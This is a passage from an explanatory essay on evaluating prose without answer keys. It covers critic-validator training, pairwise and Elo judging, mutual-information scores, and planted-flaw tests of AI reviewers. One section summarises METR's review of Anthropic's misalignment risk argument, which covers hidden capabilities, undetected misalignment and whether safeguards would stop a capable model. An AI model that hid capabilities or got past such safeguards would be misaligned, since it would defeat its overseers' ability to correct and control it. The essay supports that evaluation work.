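
max over authors, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)]

where E is the average over tasks, answers and criteria. An answer meets every criterion only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so a perfect critic would need just one check per answer.

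The researchers tested their method on biographies, using the measure of factual precision that CORE was designed to protect. For eight-sentence biographies, it raised precision from 65.3% to 88.9% with 76,800 checks. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but needed 438,949 checks. On programming tasks, the researchers' method scored slightly higher than one that ran a fixed set of tests, and it used 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million.

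The team also tried replacing the validator's decisions with random ones, and using a critic that did not learn during training. These are the results for a smaller model:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

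Training with a random validator made the biographies slightly worse than no training. The fixed critic produced the highest precision, but partly because the author wrote fewer facts. With the critic that kept learning, precision was nearly as high, and the author wrote more correct facts than before training. This is some evidence that a good critic can improve accuracy without making a text less informative, although the required number of sentences also limited how much the author could leave out.

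A council that wanted to use this method would need a validator for each kind of objection a critic might raise:

| Criterion | Who or what could decide |
|---|---|
| Car entries in the other city fell by 11% | Its published traffic counts |
| The revenue figures add up | A spreadsheet |
| The memo defines "traffic" | Any careful reader |
| The charge will cut car entries by at least 15% | Traffic counts a year later |
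| The other city is similar enough to compare | Experts, who may disagree |
| The benefits justify the cost to drivers | The councillors themselves |

If the council allowed only the criteria that are easiest to validate, it would mostly check supporting facts, as factual precision does. Allowing every objection would give the critic a reason to choose those that experts most often misjudge.

The method also doesn't penalise an empty memo unless one of the criteria does. The council could add a criterion that any reader could check, such as "the memo gives a range for the change in weekday car entries". But it would have to think of this before commissioning the memo, or rely on the critic to suggest it.

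### Experts on a company's risk report

Expert reviewers already criticise important arguments that have no validator. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, breaks its argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

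This is roughly the breakdown that Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask an author for, although most of the headings give probabilities in words. For example, the claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four subclaims that it is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger wording, but only if their evidence is reasonably independent. A critic can question that independence without knowing whether the models are misaligned.

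METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

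If METR had given only a verdict on the conclusion, readers would have missed this disagreement, which matters for later models. Safeguards that keep the risk low now may continue to work as models improve, but if the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, the next model could be dangerous. METR's criticism therefore made the argument more informative even though it left the conclusion unchanged.

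The review also shows how much a critic's findings depend on access and methods. Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. They were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the risk was low. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

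METR raised similar objections to another part of the company's case, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. In May 2026, it found that this section of an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It then prepared an updated review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In November, after getting much more access to the company's data, it reviewed the August version of the section. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

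None of these disputes has a trusted answer, and a year without a catastrophe would be compatible with both explanations of why the risk was low. A more direct test would give a model every chance to get past the safeguards in a contained setting. If the model failed only because it lacked the ability, that would support METR's explanation. If the safeguards also stopped models with more than enough ability to cause harm, that would support relying on the safeguards.

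## Whether comparing rival answers reveals which says more

A critic who looks only for errors can pass a memo that is sound but contains little information. If several analysts write about the same charge, the council can also compare their memos. KaPilot could use a solver for this comparison, but memos need another method.

One substitute for a reference answer is to ask a judge which of two memos is better. Another is to measure how much each memo reveals about what the other analysts wrote, so nobody has to judge quality.

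### Turning wins into a ranking

Four memos make six pairs, and the council needs a way to turn six verdicts into one ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, which the mathematics contest used for questioners and answerers, is simpler when memos compete directly. If memo A has strength β_A and memo B has strength β_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts together.

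Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale but change after every comparison. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, use the standard version:

E_A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

new R_A = R_A + 32 × (S_A − E_A)

R_A and R_B are the current ratings, E_A is A's expected score, and S_A is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. If A is rated 1600 and B is rated 1500, A's expected score is 0.64. A gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss.

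Elo updates ratings after each comparison, so the order of comparisons affects the result. Suppose two memos start at 1500 and each beats the other once. The memo that wins second finishes about 3 points ahead, while Bradley-Terry rates them equal.

Researchers use rankings built from pairwise comparisons to test the judges that made the comparisons. For example, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* turned a model's choices between pairs of papers into an Elo ranking of 38 papers, then compared that ranking with how quickly the papers had gained citations.

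Both methods assume that each memo has a single strength, but a judge's preferences can run in circles. Suppose three memos rank as follows, and the judge prefers whichever memo is better in two of the three respects:

| | Specific | Well supported | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Memo B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Memo C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Each memo wins once, so Bradley-Terry rates all three equal, and the ratings don't show that A is the most specific. Huang and Zhou cite earlier evidence that LLM judges have circular preferences. In this example, the cycle arises without bias or carelessness, because the question "which is better?" mixes informativeness with other qualities. A council that wants to know which memo excludes more should ask that instead.

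### What swapping the order repairs

An LLM judge may favour a memo because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual fix is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the answers, which cancels any constant advantage for the first position. If a judge gives memo A a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%.

But suppose a judge always gives the first memo 90%. The average for every pair is then 50%, which is unbiased and useless.

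*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models choose between research proposals. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The team averaged the results from both orders, but the models that shifted most still tended to be less accurate. A large shift is therefore a reason to trust a judge less, and a council comparing two memos can measure it without knowing which memo is better.

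### Padding, polish and hedging

Swapping the order of two answers does not remove a judge's bias toward length or style, because neither changes with position. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, measured the effect of such features by rewriting texts without adding information and checking whether their scores rose. Their judges scored one text at a time against a reference, but a judge that gives a padded text a higher score would presumably also prefer it in a pair.

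Three of the datasets consist of reviews of papers or essays. In at least one of these datasets, each of the four judge models gave significantly higher scores to reviews with meaningless filler sentences. Rephrasing reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, also raised the scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.25 standard deviations and those from GPT-5-mini by 0.17.

The results for hedging are more worrying. On one set of essay reviews, all four judges gave higher scores after a rewrite that made every claim noncommittal, such as changing "is effective" to "may have some merit". They also gave higher scores after a rewrite that made every claim as extreme as possible. Plain rephrasing raised scores on that dataset too, so smoother prose may explain the increases. Even so, the judges did not lower their scores when the reviews lost content, and a judge like that could score "the charge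 may have some effect on traffic" above "the charge will cut traffic".

The judges also gave high scores to some texts written from little information. Xu and colleagues replaced answers to medical questions with ones that a language model wrote from minimal context, such as the question alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the replacements 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 higher. Some of these higher scores may be correct, because the model that wrote the replacements could have known more medicine than the original answers contained.

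Another known bias is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own text. It is hard to measure because the model's own answers may be better. The council can limit the problem by choosing a judge from a different developer than the models its analysts use, although models from different developers may still favour similar text.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

A judge could avoid all these biases and still choose the wrong memo. TASTE is useful here because its research proposals resemble policy memos. Both argue for a course of action, have no answer key, and depend partly on future events for their value.

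Baig and colleagues began with 93 proposals by professional AI safety researchers. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 questions. Because Opus wrote all the new proposals, self-preference gives a judge no reason to favour either proposal in a pair.

Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, judged the proposals. Four of them took each question. They scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test a preference, Baig and colleagues compared it with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. These are the rates of agreement for proposals that answered the same question:

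| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so experienced researchers mostly did not share each other's preferences. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only where researchers were confident, raising agreement from 59% to 68%. Each figure comes from about 70 comparisons, so the increase could be partly luck.

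The discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In 23% they had different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Councillors who compare memos about a charge would probably disagree for similar reasons.

The benchmark includes only clear cases, in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal could appear in more than ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Baig and colleagues estimate, mostly by combining scores from different people, that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. Agreement was 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals.

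The models did much worse, with accuracies from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best, rising from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and the others all scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of skill, because if all 19 models tested had guessed at random, the best would have reached about 60% roughly half the time. General ability did not seem to help much, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

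Fable 5 did better on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, choosing correctly in 69% of 74 pairs. Given its overall score, it chose correctly in only about 4 of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although judges were instructed not to focus on that. When the team removed the question, accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

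Rival memos about a charge all answer the same question, so the 69% is probably the wrong figure for a council to rely on. But a council does want its question answered, so what lowered a model's score here might help the model compare memos.

A low score on TASTE also shows only that a model's preferences differ from those of a few researchers, who spent about ten minutes on each proposal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) judged a related ability by results instead. Models and human experts each received a research problem, chose experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best expert attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result is a reason not to treat expert preference as the truth, although choosing experiments for a fixed problem differs from choosing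 which problem deserves attention. A council can't run its policy forty times to find out which analyst has better judgement, so it depends more on preferences than an AI laboratory does.

### Better thresholds, not better rankings

People often recommend comparisons over scores because LLM judges score generously. Huang and Zhou tested this advice on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, using the human reviewers' average scores as the target. In their main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, read only titles and abstracts. It either rated each paper from 1 to 10 or chose between two papers at a time, and the researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings on the same scale.

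| | Rating each paper | Elo from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human scores, 232 papers | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Share of papers below 6 that the method also put below 6, 232 papers | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Agreement on accepting or rejecting, 11,513 papers | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| The same, with the threshold adjusted | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Model calls per paper, 11,513 papers | 3 | 12.5 |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the papers about equally well. But the direct ratings clustered between 6 and 8, so almost every paper passed a threshold of 6. The Elo scores were more spread out, partly because the researchers had stretched them to run from 1 to 10. When the researchers set each method's threshold to reject the correct proportion of papers, direct rating did slightly better than Elo and cost about a quarter as much.

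Neither method was good. A single human reviewer agreed with the average of the others at 0.341, and rejecting every paper would have been correct more often than any method Huang and Zhou tried on the full set. A stronger model might be more accurate, but ordering papers would still be a different task from setting a threshold.

For a council choosing one memo from four, only the order matters, so pairwise judging loses its main advantage. It can still break ties, which are common with ratings (87 of the 232 papers shared the top score). But it can't show whether any memo is good enough. If all four say in different words that the charge "can affect traffic", one will still win, just as "true" would win among three empty specifications.

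### What one memo reveals about another

For the other kind of comparison, suppose two analysts study the same large set of cities without seeing each other's work. If both have learned something about each city, their answers about the same city should match more often than their answers about different cities. An analyst who always writes "can affect traffic" gives answers that match the other analyst's equally well whether or not they are about the same city.

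*Mutual information* measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Suppose each analyst predicts either a large or a small fall in car entries, each prediction is equally common, and the pairs of predictions are distributed like this:

| | B predicts a large fall | B predicts a small fall |
|---|---|---|
| A predicts a large fall | 40% | 10% |
| A predicts a small fall | 10% | 40% |

If the answers were unrelated, every cell would contain 25%. There are several ways to measure the distance from that baseline. With p(x, y) for the share in a cell and p(x) and p(y) for the overall shares of the two answers, the standard measure is

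Σ p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

which is 0.28 bits here. A simpler alternative, called total variation, is

½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x) p(y)|

which is 0.30. For this table, that is also the rate at which the analysts agree about the same city (80%) minus the rate at which they agree about different cities (50%).

These measures are attractive because of a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. If somebody rewrites A's answers without learning anything more about the cities or about B's answers, the mutual information with B can't rise. For example, if an editor reverses one in five of A's predictions at random, the analysts agree 68% of the time instead of 80%, and total variation falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Adding filler, polish or a more confident tone can't raise the mutual information either, but it could raise the score an LLM judge gives.

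The inequality does not show whether an answer is true. Mutual information measures how much information an answer carries about a city, and a consistently wrong answer can carry as much as a right one. If the editor reverses *all* of A's predictions, mutual information stays the same, because anyone who knows they were reversed can reverse them back.

### GEM and TVD-MI

Nobody can fill in such a table for whole memos, because almost every memo is unique, so researchers use language models to estimate how closely two texts are related. Xu and colleagues explain two existing methods.

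GEM uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. If x is the memo under test and y is a rival memo, its score is

log p(y | x) − log p(y)

GEM measures how much more predictable the rival answer becomes once the model has read x. Suppose the rival includes the sentence "car entries will fall by about 11%", and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000 on its own and 1 in 500 after reading the analyst's memo. The sentence is then 20 times more likely, and it contributes the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. If the memo says only that the charge can affect traffic, the probability may hardly change, and the contribution is close to 0. GEM requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

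TVD-MI needs only yes-or-no answers from a language model. The model judges whether the memo describes the same thing as a rival memo on the same city, then whether it describes the same thing as a memo on an unrelated city. The memo scores well if the first answer is yes and the second is no. Averaging these scores over many cities gives an estimate of total variation.

The weakness of TVD-MI is that two memos can be easy to match for trivial reasons. "The Northtown charge can affect traffic" contains almost no information, but the city's name is enough to match it with another memo about Northtown. Consistent with this, TVD-MI scores in five of seven datasets did not fall significantly when a rewrite cut the text to about a tenth of its length.

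Xu and colleagues therefore propose a version that splits the rival memo into separate claims and checks whether the analyst's memo supports each one. It then does the same with claims from an unrelated memo. Just naming Northtown no longer helps much, because the analyst's memo has to support the rival memo's claims about Northtown.

### How the measures held up

The experiments covered peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Xu and colleagues checked how well each score matched human ratings, and also altered the texts in two ways. *Degradations*, such as deleting every other sentence, remove information and should lower the score. *Manipulations*, such as inserting filler, add no information and should not raise it.

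| Method | Correlation with human ratings | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four LLM judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| TVD-MI on statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The correlations are ranges across the four datasets with suitable human ratings. LLM judges agreed with people most closely but were by far the easiest to manipulate. This vulnerability matters for councils because most evaluations of a judge report only how often it agrees with people.

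Ordinary TVD-MI's perfect record against manipulation is less impressive given that it also missed 15 of the 37 degradations, including reversals of a review's verdict in two datasets. A score that hardly reacts to anything will not reward manipulation. The statement version detected all but three degradations, so insensitivity doesn't explain its record. A better model doesn't explain it either, because Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded 20 manipulations as an ordinary judge but none when it answered the questions for the statement version.

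All three degradations this version missed were fluent texts written from minimal context. Of the texts in these tests, they most resemble a memo by a competent author with nothing to say, so the misses are more serious than they look from the count. The method did detect such texts on the peer reviews, though.

Only two of the seven datasets included peer answers to compare a text with. The rest used trusted references, which a council would not have. On the two with peer answers, manipulation succeeded in 6 of 12 tests against GEM, 7 to 12 against the judges and none against either version of TVD-MI. This is good evidence that the statement version works without an answer key, but it comes entirely from reviews of papers and essays.

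The theorem does not guarantee these results either, because it applies to true mutual information and the scores are estimates. Xu and colleagues show that if an estimate is never wrong by more than ε, a rewrite can raise the expected score by at most 2ε. For unusual texts, ε may be large. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed list of manipulations, so a model trained against the score might find others.

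### Rivals that share their mistakes

These methods assume that the answers are linked only by their subject. Two analysts who copied the same report about a city would agree without either having learned anything about the city. Language models trained on much the same text may also agree for reasons unrelated to the subject, even without copying.

Suppose two models have learned a false rule that charges work well in cities with a river, and half the cities have one. The models agree about every city. Their mutual information is 1 bit and their total variation is 0.50, the highest possible for two equally common answers. The two careful analysts in the earlier table scored only 0.30. If rivers have nothing to do with traffic, a careful analyst whose only rivals were these models would score close to 0.

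AI reviewers show some sign of this problem. Huang and Zhou cite a study of 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, which found that AI reviewers agreed with each other too much. The council can reduce the risk by commissioning memos from people and models that use different evidence. One analyst might use traffic counts and another surveys of drivers. Ten memos from one model would mostly measure that model's consistency.

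The analysts must also work separately. If one of them can see a rival's memo, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, because copying a sentence from that memo would raise the score. Even analysts who work separately could guess what the others will write and include the conventional points.

### An insight that no rival has

The same reliance on agreement penalises originality. Suppose the rival memos contain ten statements about the city, and a memo on another city contains ten more. An analyst's first draft supports eight of the rivals' statements and one from the other city's memo, so it scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The analyst then discovers that the city everyone used for comparison opened a rail line in the same year it introduced its charge, and lowers the forecast. The new draft is more useful to the council, but it supports only five of the rivals' statements, so its score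 falls to 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

KaPilot can keep a clause that appears in only one candidate specification, because a verifier confirms it. A memo has no such verifier, so the comparison relies on agreement between rival memos instead. CORE would at least keep an unusual finding and check it against a source. Under an information measure, a surprising claim counts in a memo's favor only if another analyst made the same claim.

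Waiting for later work would help with some of these cases. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares research proposals with later publications, so a proposal could get credit for an idea that other people reached only afterwards.

Until then, a council could use a low score as a reason to reread a memo but not to discard it, since the memo may be either empty or original. To find out which, the council could already run the statement version in both directions and list the claims that appear in only one memo. An empty memo would have almost no such claims, while the original one would have the rail line, whose opening date a critic can check.

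## Whether planted flaws show that an evaluator of prose works

A council that uses a language model to judge memos can't tell from the verdicts whether the model would notice an empty memo. The council could test this by damaging a memo on purpose and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The idea comes from mutation testing, which rates a program's specification or its tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes the share of mutants that the tests detect, or *kill*, as a standard measure of test quality. Planting flaws in a memo instead rates the evaluator that reads it. A high score gives the council a reason to trust that evaluator with other memos, but it doesn't show how informative any of those memos is.

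### Three flaws in one memo

Suppose the memo reports what happened in a city with a similar charge and includes a table of that city's traffic counts. A tester makes three copies, each with one flaw:

| Flaw | Original | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The charge cut car entries by 11% | The charge cut car entries by 17% |
| Reversed cause | Traffic fell because the city introduced the charge | The city introduced the charge because traffic was falling |
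| Lost detail | The charge cut car entries by 11% | The charge affected car entries |

The changed number and the reversed cause make the memo false, while the copy with the lost detail is still true but gives the council less information. An evaluator could catch both false statements and still give full marks to a memo that contains almost no information, so only the lost detail tests whether the evaluator responds to informativeness.

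### Using planted flaws to improve a rubric

*MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric like a test suite. If a rubric covers an important quality, damaging that quality in a good answer should lower the score.

They took the planted flaws from real answers. For 1,000 tasks, a language model compared a preferred answer with a rejected one and listed what was wrong with the rejected one. It then grouped the defects into 201 reusable mutation operators. Each operator specifies a change to an answer, the quality it damages, when it applies and how to make it. For example, one operator keeps the final answer but inserts an invalid step into the reasoning.

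For a new task, Mubric works as follows:

1. One model writes a rubric, and another writes a reference answer.
2. Mubric selects suitable operators and applies each one separately to the reference answer.
3. A model checks that each altered answer contains the intended flaw and is worse than the original.
4. A judge scores the original and altered answers with the rubric.
5. If the rubric penalises a flaw too little, a model rewrites the rubric. Mubric keeps the new version only if it does better on the same flaws.

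The reference answer is not an answer key, since nobody has confirmed that it is correct. Let ΔS be the fall in the total score, which runs from 0 to 100, and Δsᵢ the fall on criterion i, which runs from 0 to 4. The rubric detects a flaw if

ΔS ≥ 8 or max Δsᵢ ≥ 2

The second threshold exists because a flaw may damage only one quality, and the other criteria would then dilute its effect on the total. If a flaw meets neither threshold, the judge scores it three more times and the majority decides.

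One task asked how many words people speak on Earth each day. The altered answer multiplied 130 by 60 and got 78,000 instead of 7,800, but kept the original final estimate. The rubric already required consistent arithmetic, yet the judge gave both the original and altered answers 100. After Mubric rewrote the criterion to require that every intermediate calculation be correct, the altered answer scored 0 out of 4 on it and 82 overall. Evidently, a judge won't always apply a requirement that is in the rubric.

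### What 57% means when answers can tie

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on 703 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, using two judge models. With Mubric's rubrics, the judges picked the preferred answer 57.27% of the time, 7.48 percentage points more than with the best rival method's rubrics.

A rubric picks an answer only if that answer gets the higher score, so a tie has no winner. One rival scored just 17% on a set of chat tasks. Misleading presentation may have drawn the judge to some wrong answers, but a score that low suggests that ties counted as errors. If so, the 57% and the rivals' scores, most of them below 50%, can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing.

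Counting ties as errors can change which method looks better. Suppose one rubric ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 49%, but it would be 64% if coin flips settled the ties. Another rubric ties on 10% of pairs and is right on 64% of the rest, so its accuracy is 58%, or 63% with coin flips. The second rubric has the higher reported accuracy although it is slightly worse at telling good answers from bad.

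Something like this may explain part of Mubric's lead. About 60% of it comes from that set of chat tasks, which makes up less than a fifth of the test. Every rival scored below 36% on those tasks. Breaking ties is still useful, because a council can't choose between two memos with the same score, but the result doesn't show that Mubric's rubrics are 7 points better at recognising quality.

The planted flaws themselves seem to help. With the weaker judge model, accuracy rose from 47.9% before any flaws were planted to 51.8% afterwards. Rewriting the rubric without feedback from planted flaws lowered accuracy to 45.4%. Inventing new operators for each task, instead of using the 201 drawn from real defects, lowered it to 44.2%.

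### Judges of software diagrams

Designs are another kind of work with no single right answer. A *class diagram* shows the main concepts in a software system and their attributes and relationships. Two engineers can draw different diagrams from the same description, and both can be acceptable.

In *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026) used 11 operators to damage 50 such diagrams, for example by removing a concept or adding one from an unrelated subject, and produced 547 mutants. Three language models, each with two prompts, then listed the problems in each diagram. A mutant counted as killed if one of the listed problems was close enough in meaning to a description of the planted flaw. Overall, the judges killed 82.4% of the mutants.

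The team then compared this score with the judgement of people. Annotators examined 428 problems that the same judges had reported in ten undamaged diagrams, and decided which were valid:

| Model | Planted flaws found | Reported problems that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |

Counting only planted flaws can overrate a judge, because one that complains about everything will usually mention the planted flaw. The first two models look equally good by that count, but nearly two-thirds of gpt-5-mini's complaints about undamaged diagrams were wrong.

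Across the six combinations of model and prompt, the two measures correlated at 0.62 and agreed on the order of 11 of the 15 pairs. With only six points, that correlation could easily have arisen by chance. The human labels were also somewhat unreliable, since annotators initially agreed on only 65% of the problems. Delcourt and colleagues reasonably recommend using planted flaws for early comparisons and for finding specific weaknesses, while still having people assess false alarms.

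### Reviewers of scientific papers

Scientific papers resemble policy memos more closely, because both use evidence to argue for a conclusion. Several teams have planted errors in papers to test AI reviewers.

The most careful test of false alarms is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The team took 15 recent papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and made one clean copy and three flawed copies of each. Every flawed copy contained a general error, a mathematical error, a numerical error and a misused citation, except in the case of one paper that had too few equations. Across the three flawed copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. For example, a subtle numerical error might change a second decimal place, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The team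 planted 357 errors and tested 12 reviewing systems.

Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions helped the two weaker models most. The team's own system, Skepthical, which runs calculations and reads the cited papers, found the most errors in astrophysics, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most in machine learning.

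On the clean copies, fewer than 9% of each system's complaints about the astrophysics papers were clearly false, leaving aside two small open models that did badly throughout. For the machine learning papers, the share ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical had low rates (2.8% and 4.0%), but its own mathematics module decided which mathematical complaints were false.

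In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to plant errors in papers, each undermining one of the paper's main claims. They tested five models from 2025 on 713 altered papers. The best, GPT-5, included the error among its ten guesses 39.1% of the time and put it first only 9% of the time. These figures are low partly because the team kept an error only if the model that planted it could not find it again.

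*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) used 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. Its system, which keeps a log of claims to verify as it reads, mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, compared with 21% for the best alternative. The system sometimes logged an error but left it out of the review. Because it runs on a small model and the comparison did not include the strongest models of 2026, current models could probably do much better than 27%.

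Three other studies add to the picture:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. With GPT-5.5, a system that keeps a running summary of the paper found 68.4% of the faulty reasoning, against 36.8% for a single request to the same model.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93.
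- Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors after checking that a reader could detect each one. Two older models found 12.1% of them, and 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's claims.

| Test | Planted errors | Found by the best system | Rate of false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | 2.8% |
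| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 | 81% | 13% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | four types, eight fields | 72% | not measured |
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | not measured |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | 39% in ten guesses | not measured |
| Fang and colleagues | 115 | 27% | not measured |
| Alharbi | 145 | 25% | not measured |

The detection rates can't be compared because the models, prompts and difficulty differ too much. The last column shows a more serious problem. Litvak's best system caught 71 errors in the ten papers but made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. When Nguyen and colleagues released their system to the public, the most common complaints were about false alarms and trivial objections. The nearest figure for Fang and colleagues' system comes from an audit of its reviews of ordinary papers, in which people traced 84% of the points to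 accurate evidence.

A council can reduce this problem by giving the evaluator the original memo and the damaged one in separate sessions, and counting only the complaints unique to the damaged copy.

### Flaws that do no harm

An *equivalent mutant* behaves like the original program, so nobody should expect a test to detect it. Software testers can often rule out equivalence by running the mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), for instance, uses a larger set of tests to confirm automatically whether a mutant that passed the basic tests is really faulty.

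An altered argument can't be run to see whether it has become worse, so someone has to judge it. People who checked samples of the errors in FLAWS accepted 53 of 59 planted by one model and 57 of 59 planted by another. Most of the rejected errors only restated an assumption or limitation already in the original paper. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that 10 did little damage.

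Mubric leaves this judgement to a language model. If the model fails to recognise that a vaguer answer is worse, Mubric discards that answer before applying the rubric. As a result, the rubric is never applied to the flaws that models find hardest to recognise.

A planted flaw can improve a memo. Suppose a memo forecasts that traffic will fall by "at least 15%", but its only evidence is an 11% fall elsewhere. A tester who changes the forecast to "will cut traffic" removes information but also removes an unsupported claim. An evaluator would be right to raise the memo's score, but the test would count that as a failure.

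### Contradictions are easier to find than gaps

If the tester changes 11% to 17% in one sentence, the table of traffic counts still shows 11%. An evaluator can catch the error by comparing the two figures, without knowing anything about traffic. Real weaknesses in a memo are often harder to see. Suppose the tester deletes the only sentence saying that the other city opened a rail line in the year it introduced its charge. The remaining text is consistent, so the evaluator has to think to ask what else changed that year.

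The experiments mostly support this. In the astrophysics papers, the best system for numerical errors found 91% of them, but the best system for misused citations found only 47%. Misused citations are harder to find because they may look fine until somebody reads the cited paper, and one system opened none of the cited papers even though it had access to them.

Missing information is also hard to notice. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. For one of them, he removed a paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. His first set of errors had been too easy to find, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting text instead of inserting mistakes. Among the 11 operators for class diagrams, the three that remove something had the lowest detection rates, 62% to 73%, whereas judges noticed 98% of attributes added from an unrelated subject.

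Contradictions are not always easy to detect, though. Alharbi deliberately left the contradicting evidence in each paper, yet neither model detected any reversed trends under the ordinary prompt.

Some researchers avoid leaving contradictions by editing the whole text to fit the flaw. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, created the errors that Fang and colleagues later used. They mapped how a paper's results support its conclusions and its main finding, then broke one of those links and adjusted the related passages. For example, they turned a correlation into a causal claim, or swapped cause and effect. As a control, they made harmless changes, such as switching between American and British spelling. The planted flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic reviewers of the time produced.

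### Planted errors and natural ones

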